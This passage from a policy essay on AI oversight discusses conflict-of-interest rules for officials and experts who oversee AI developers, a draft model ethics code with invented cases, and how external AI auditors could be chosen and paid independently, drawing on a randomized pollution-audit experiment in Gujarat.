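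Longer bans are popular with lawmakers. The *Promoting the Unbiased Role of Employees in the Executive Act* (2026) proposes a five-year ban for former senior officials. The Senate has passed a different bill on conflicts after government service, the *Conflict-free Leaving Employment and Activity Restrictions Path Act*. Five years would be too long for an AI tester, because most of what she knows about particular models will be out of date much sooner.

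Britain's experience shows how much conflict-of-interest rules depend on enforcement. Until the government closed it in October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised former ministers and senior officials on new jobs, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers' cases, and the Civil Service Commission handles those of senior officials. The government can also ask a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay severance pay.

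That penalty is better than none, but severance is only a quarter of a minister's annual salary, much less than an AI developer might offer. A body could instead make developers promise not to employ its members on restricted work. Developers have already agreed to other controls, and a public breach by OpenAI or Google would be easier to discover than a former official's private conversation.

A cooling-off period on entry keeps a new official from handling matters that involve her old employer while her friendships and loyalties there are fresh. Obama's ethics pledge set this period at two years, twice as long as the general federal rule on impartiality. I know of no good evidence on the best length, and it probably depends on whether she hopes to go back.

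### Meetings, gifts and donations

The European Commission publishes details of its commissioners' meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. A similar register for AI oversight would list who attended each meeting, what they discussed and which documents the company handed over. Researchers could then check who gets access, though the register would not prevent favours. Brown and Huang could study meetings at Obama's White House only because his administration released its visitor logs.

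A register can make conversations less frank, so it need not describe a security flaw or list every call between engineers. The body could also delay sensitive entries until the developer has fixed the problem, but the register should still record that the meeting took place.

U.S. federal employees may generally accept gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 per year from any one company. An AI oversight body could ban gifts from AI developers, except refreshments at meetings, and pay its own travel costs. Few experts would refuse to serve because of these rules.

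Political donations are much harder to restrict. US financial regulators have a rule that puts the burden on the donor. For two years after an investment adviser gives more than a small amount to certain officials, it cannot be paid for managing their government's money. A federal appeals court upheld a similar rule for municipal bond dealers in 1995.

These rules cover contributions to officials, but most of the AI industry's largest gifts go to independent super PACs. The US Constitution strongly protects such spending, so a rule that companies must forgo it to attend standards meetings would probably face a legal challenge. A government could also use the rule to punish companies that support the opposition.

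A duty to step aside is safer. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a West Virginia judge should have withdrawn from a coal company's case because its chief executive had spent about $3 million to help elect him. The court considered how large this was relative to other spending in the election, and whether the case was already likely to come before the judge when the money was spent. An ethics adviser could apply the same two tests to an elected official who oversees AI.

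This would let a developer get rid of a demanding official by donating to her side. The code should therefore let her continue if her party returns the money promptly. If the money went to a group she doesn't control, the adviser would have to decide whether the donation gives her any real reason to be grateful.

### Membership and dismissal

The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can warn regulators about dangerous models. The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers, take no instructions and publish a declaration of interests. It does not say how recently a member may have worked for a provider, so the rule's strictness depends largely on how the European Commission applies it.

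An oversight panel can be independent without being balanced. A panel of computer scientists with no financial ties could still lack anyone who understands hospitals, consumer protection or small companies. To address this problem, FDA advisory committees usually include a voting consumer representative and a nonvoting industry representative. AI developers could similarly speak at an oversight body's meetings without voting on the standards that apply to them.

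The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted less specific guidelines on conflicts of interest in 2003. They list remedies such as selling an interest, withdrawing from a decision, moving to other duties and resigning. They are most useful here because they call for a remedy proportionate to the official's role. The person who schedules tests need not meet every condition that applies to the person who decides whether to publish the results.

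All these rules are weak if one person can dismiss everyone who applies them. The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) and other cabinet officers whom Trump can dismiss. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed Jay Clayton's appointment to lead the force but complained that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have" (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

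The FCC has somewhat stronger formal protections. Its commissioners need Senate approval and serve five-year terms, and no more than three of the five can belong to the same party. But legal protection against dismissal may not hold. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

It would be safer to put the ethics adviser outside the executive branch. Leaders of both parties in Congress could appoint the adviser, who would investigate and publish findings but would not remove anyone. Since 2024, Britain's independent adviser on ministerial standards has been able to open inquiries without the prime minister's permission, but the prime minister still appoints the adviser and decides on any punishment.

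### Whether strict rules deter experts

The strongest evidence that strict rules can deter people comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out US medical research. In 2005 it banned its scientists from consulting for drug companies and planned to make many employees sell shares in the industry. It later limited the compulsory sales mainly to senior staff. In an NIH survey reported by The Washington Post in 2006, nearly 40% of the agency's research scientists said they were looking for other jobs or considering it because of the rules.

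People who consider leaving often stay, and the loss of consulting income probably mattered more to them than the ban on shares. The FDA has also long recruited scientists despite its own ban. But AI researchers can earn far more in industry than in government, so an oversight body should avoid rules that cost them money and achieve nothing.

Tax relief removes part of the cost of selling shares. A regular federal employee can get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale. If she then puts the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days, she postpones the tax on her gain. On shares bought for $100,000 and sold for $1 million, the federal tax could be as much as $214,200, at the top rate of 23.8%. She will owe it when she sells the new investment, but until then the whole $1 million stays invested.

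Special government employees don't qualify, so Congress would have to extend the relief to outside experts who must sell. It would be fair to limit the extension to sales the code requires. A September 2025 bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would make a smaller change by specifying which authorities may issue certificates, according to congress.wiki (2025).

Selling is also less unusual than critics of strict rules suggest. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum kept his stake in an investment firm but sold millions of dollars of other AI-related investments in 2025, making between $2.5 million and $15.1 million in capital gains, according to ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*.

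Narrow recusals help an oversight body keep experts who have worked for AI developers. A former OpenAI engineer who has sold her shares would have to avoid OpenAI's cases for two years, but she could test Google's models from her first week and help write general standards. A ban on everyone who had recently worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and it would prevent few conflicts of interest that selling shares and recusal don't already prevent.

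### A model code

The draft rules below would suit a body that negotiates standards with developers, tests their models or reviews their reports. "Participant" means a developer that has joined the arrangement.

1. **People covered.** The code covers everyone who votes, tests models, drafts standards or sees confidential material. It makes no difference whether they are paid or work for the government.
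2. **Holdings.** Members, their spouses and their minor children may not hold shares, options, unvested awards or a share of fund profits in any company on a published list. The list includes participants, their main rivals and their main suppliers. Diversified funds are exempt. New members have 90 days to sell and may not work on anything that affects the holding until they do.
3. **Other interests.** Members declare relevant interests of adult relatives and close friends that they know about. They step aside when a reasonable, informed outsider would doubt their impartiality.
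4. **Former employers.** For two years after leaving a participant, a member takes no part in matters specific to it.
5. **Later jobs.** A member who discusses a job with a participant reports it within three days and leaves that company's cases. For a year after leaving the body, testers may not help a participant prepare for its tests or contact the body on its behalf. Members who made decisions may not work for a participant at all during that year, and the government pays them if they can't find other suitable work.
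6. **Exceptions.** Only the ethics adviser may grant a waiver. It names the interest, its approximate value, the task and the reason nobody else can do it. The body publishes it before the work starts, and it expires after six months.
7. **Meetings and gifts.** The body publishes its meetings with participants within 14 days, with security details removed. Members accept no gifts from participants beyond refreshments.
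8. **Donations.** Participants disclose political gifts above $10,000 by the company, its directors and its chief executive, including gifts to groups that hide their donors. For two years, elected members whose party or campaign accepted such a gift leave the donor's cases to others, unless the recipient returns it within 30 days. The ethics adviser decides whether a gift to an independent group calls for the same step.
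9. **Appointments.** Members serve fixed terms and include people from the groups that AI risks affect. Participants may speak but not vote. The body publishes reasons for any dismissal.
10. **The ethics adviser.** Leaders of both parties in the legislature appoint the adviser, who can open inquiries and publishes the findings.
11. **Breaches.** Members without a conflict review any decision that a breach may have affected. A participant that helps someone break the code loses its place in standards meetings, but the body continues to test its models.

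Under the last rule, a company guilty of misconduct loses its say in setting the standards but is not expelled. Because oversight is voluntary, expulsion would free the company from the checks that its misconduct made more necessary. Losing its say is still a real penalty because competitors keep theirs.

### Three invented cases

#### Ana, a researcher with unvested shares

Ana leaves a developer to test models for the government. She owns $1 million of its shares, which cost her $100,000, and by leaving she gives up another $600,000 of shares she would have received. Under the code, she gets a certificate of divestiture, sells the shares she owns and postpones the tax on her gain. If the company isn't listed, she may need its help to find a buyer, and until she sells, she works on tools for testing models instead of testing models herself.

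The unvested shares are more difficult. If they kept vesting, the developer would in effect be paying her while she worked for its overseer, which rule 2 forbids. Most companies would cancel them. The developer could instead give them to her before she starts. US law may allow this, because the Supreme Court held in *Crandon v. United States* (1990) that Boeing had not broken the law on outside pay by making payments to executives before they joined the government.

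A special payment from the developer could still leave her grateful to it. Federal rules already require two years' recusal from a former employer's matters after an unusual payment of more than $10,000, the same period as rule 4. If the developer gives her nothing, she loses $600,000 by entering government, and neither tax relief nor a narrow recusal would recover that money. Some good candidates would refuse the job because of a loss that large.

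#### Tom, a minister whose party received a donation

Tom is the AI minister in a country like Britain. Eight months ago his party accepted £400,000 from an AI developer that now wants him to review its account of a serious incident. He gained nothing personally and did not ask for the money, but his party will need donors at the next election.

The code lets Tom continue to work on general AI policy but not on this incident. Passing the case to another minister achieves little, because she belongs to the same party. A permanent official should decide it and publish the reasons, although this reduces accountability because voters cannot remove an official. Eight months after the gift, it is too late for the party to lift the restriction by returning the money. This time limit stops a party from keeping a donation until it becomes inconvenient and then returning it to avoid the restriction.

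#### Leila, an unpaid adviser with a venture fund

Leila works for the oversight body two days a month without pay. Her venture fund owns $40 million of shares in one participant, and she receives 10% of the fund's profits. If lenient standards helped the shares double in value, she would gain about $4 million. Outsiders who know only that she is unpaid know very little about her interests.

They may learn little more from existing US disclosure rules. CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren targets Elon Musk and White House crypto czar David Sacks* notes that special government employees may not have to disclose their finances unless they are above a certain pay grade. Leila also can't sell the fund's shares just because she wants to join an advisory body, since the fund has a duty to its investors.

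She therefore can't be a member unless she gives up her share of the profits from that investment and from any others in companies on the list. She could still give evidence at recorded meetings, but not see confidential reports or draft standards. The body would lose some candid advice from someone who knows many start-ups, and it should seek that knowledge from others, such as founders whose companies have no link to the participants. A waiver would be hard to justify, because she is unlikely to be the only person who understands the market.

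### What no such code can reach

A president could ignore the body's advice while owning shares in the companies it oversees. The code could bind him only if he signed it, and he could withdraw afterwards. A statute such as H.R. 10199 would constrain him more than the code, but he could veto it, and a court might have to decide how far Congress can restrict a president.

A code also depends on what members admit. Bank records can reveal a hidden shareholding, but only the member can disclose that they hope for a job at Anthropic or are afraid to annoy an old friend at Google. Rotating members between companies limits how much such feelings can affect the oversight of any one developer, but it won't help if most members already share the industry's view of which risks are serious.

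Requiring officials to sell their shares does not remove the government's own financial interests. If the Treasury takes a percentage of Nvidia's sales to China, a task force whose members own no stock will still face pressure to protect those sales. Selling shares also will not make an official more willing to contradict a president who can dismiss her, or teach her how to find a flaw in a model.

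## Who chooses and pays the external auditor

An external audit could make officials' ties to AI companies matter less. If an auditor with no stake in the result tests a developer's controls and publishes the findings, a hospital choosing a model doesn't have to rely only on a government task force.

How much this helps depends on whether the auditor would miss the same flaws as the officials. In the earlier example, 20% of new models have a serious flaw, and a model that a captured overseer has cleared has a 15.6% chance of being flawed. Suppose an auditor then clears the model too, and that this auditor catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If the auditor and the overseer make their mistakes independently, the chance of a flaw falls to 1.9%. If the auditor depends on the company and catches only 30% of flawed models, it falls only to 12%. If the auditor belongs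 to the same political circle as the officials and makes exactly the same mistakes, the chance stays at 15.6%.

The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but doesn't define "independent". Under the December milestones reported by CNA, each company hires its own auditor. Companies in many industries choose and pay their auditors, but a large experiment in India shows that this arrangement can work very badly.

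### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had needed a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

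As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

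The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. About half of them, chosen at random, followed a new system in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within two weeks or so.
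4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. There, auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. The new system made the auditors much more honest:

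| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

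About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

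Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was slightly above the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Surprise checks, for instance, would do little if auditors still won customers through a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and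 brought benefits of $7,300.

### Which features could carry over to AI

The central pool would be the easiest feature to copy. Each developer would pay a fixed fee in advance, and an outside body would pay the auditors. The pool matters more here than in Gujarat because there are only six signatories, so losing one client could ruin an auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

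Random assignment is harder when there are few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only eight firms could audit AI developers, and three of them had ties to a particular developer, the outside body could still choose at random from the other five. The developer could object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest or a security risk, but a general veto would let it shop for a lenient auditor again. Assignments should last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works.

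Repeat checks would require giving a second team access to sensitive information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest letting part of an audit team see certain information on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A second team could work under the same terms and rerun, say, one test in five. The developer would have to keep a copy of the exact version tested, because changes to a model can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

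Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest to copy. A second team can repeat a measurement of how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards, but whether a safety team has enough authority to stop a release cannot be measured. If auditors earned more only for results that others could reproduce, they would have a reason to neglect questions like this one. Removing auditors whose measurements repeatedly fail the checks would be safer.

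Even an independent auditor depends on the developer for information. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

The Gujarat results therefore give some reason to expect more honest reports on AI companies, but less reason to expect safer models. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down, and the accord gives no agency that power over AI companies.

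### Four designs

Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before the accord, according to Eastland. The embedded experts that Sanger describes would see problems earlier than a yearly auditor, but they might grow close to the engineers they work with every day.

The table compares the accord and embedded evaluators with California's process for validating auditors and Illinois's audit requirement. It shows only what each feature changes on its own, because a law can add other conditions.

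| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | The company | The company | Nobody | A committee of the company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, since it decides whom to admit | Unclear | Nobody | The company, and outsiders if an evaluator blows the whistle |
| Validation of auditors (California) | The company, from a narrower field | The company | The state | No change from validation alone |
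| A duty to have audits (Illinois) | The company | The company | No change from the duty alone | The state must at least be able to learn that the audit took place |

Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were accredited and still filed false reports. A legal duty to be audited stops a company from cancelling audits when the results are bad, but the company can still look for an auditor who will give it better results unless the law also changes who selects and pays the auditor.

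Auditors themselves have asked for rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that auditors who don't do the work properly could undercut those who do. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and could gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but the price of audits in Gujarat shows that undercutting is a real danger.

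In May 2026 Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets the safety outcomes and independent experts verify them, according to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. This prevents a participating company from choosing an easy target for its own audit, but companies can stay out of the pilot.

Customers or insurers could also demand audits, as Miles Brundage suggested to Fortune (2026). An insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to want an accurate audit. But the policy limit caps its losses, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe that would cost far more.

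### The companies' own standards body

The anonymous YAC News article *The Real AI Threat Isn’t the Machines. It’s Money, Power and Impunity* (2026) claims that three of the accord's signatories are building the body that would certify their auditors. First-hand evidence supports only part of this claim. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind had also backed bodies that certify compliance. However, certifying a developer's compliance is different from certifying its auditors.

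The claim that the planned Standards Authority would have a role in certifying auditors comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that The Next Web had not verified. The three companies reportedly hoped to launch the authority by early 2027, so they may have to hire their first auditors by the 31 December deadline, before it can certify anyone.

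The new body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Unlike FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, it would reportedly have no government oversight. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same report by 李, attributes the stall to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. If this account is right, the lack of oversight was not simply the companies' choice.

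The names under discussion for leading or advising the body raise a separate concern. They reportedly include:

- Condoleezza Rice, an external participant in the Super Intelligence Force;
- Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI;
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre.

The list also includes Arati Prabhakar, who ran Joe Biden's science office, so it isn't limited to one party. Some of the people on it had not been approached. But if the body appointed people with current roles at a developer or in the government, its certificates would offer less protection against problems that both overlook.

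### Minimum conditions for independence

The company should not choose the auditor or be able to dismiss it. An audit should meet four other conditions to be called independent.

The auditor should have no other income from the company. US law restricts the other services that financial auditors may sell to their audit clients, because an auditor could give a lenient report to protect a larger consulting contract. In AI, the ban should also cover free computing power and grants from the developer. Auditors should also disclose major donors who have invested in a developer. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction.

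AI auditors should rotate, and a three-year term seems reasonable, since changing auditors every year would waste scarce expertise. The term should be fixed and not renewable, so that the auditor can't win another one by pleasing the company. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress did not adopt it in its 2002 reform. Gujarat's three-year limit for environmental auditors did not prevent false reports, so rotation can't replace independent selection.

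The auditor needs the right to publish its conclusions, the scope of the audit and a list of any access the company refused. The company should have a short period, such as 30 days, to correct factual errors and request the removal of details that could help an attacker. Someone other than the company should settle disagreements about what to remove. If the company ends the audit early, the auditor should be free to disclose that.

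Finally, a board committee can order repairs, but it may hesitate to delay a valuable product. If it ignores a serious danger, the auditor should be able to send the full report to an agency with the power to stop the release, and confidentiality agreements should not prevent this. Congress would have to give a federal agency that power.

The accord guarantees none of these conditions, but a company could meet the first three by contract if it agreed to let an outside body choose its auditor.

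### Who would verify the verifier

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested in an October interview that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility.

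This would add something the accord lacks, but it would bring back the problem that an independent audit is supposed to reduce. Kupor's former firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI. That doesn't show he would be lenient with either company, but outsiders would have to trust that he and his colleagues wouldn't be.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards. Officials with ties to developers could use that power to approve weak standards, and those who distrust safety evaluators could use it to exclude them. The government should therefore have to publish the reasons for its decisions, and auditors should be able to challenge them in court.

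The Gujarat experiment avoided an endless series of verifiers, each checking the last, by using engineering colleges that had no business with the plants. The colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plant, so none of the plants in the experiment could become their clients. University laboratories that take no money from AI developers could play a similar role if they could build up the expertise.

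The auditor could also send its full report to two recipients that don't answer to each other, such as a federal agency and a congressional committee with members from both parties. An official who wanted to suppress a finding would then need political opponents to cooperate. Government testers could still rerun the auditor's work and publish their results, but they should not be able to withdraw the auditor's warning. An official with a tie to the company could then withhold his own warning, but not the auditor's.
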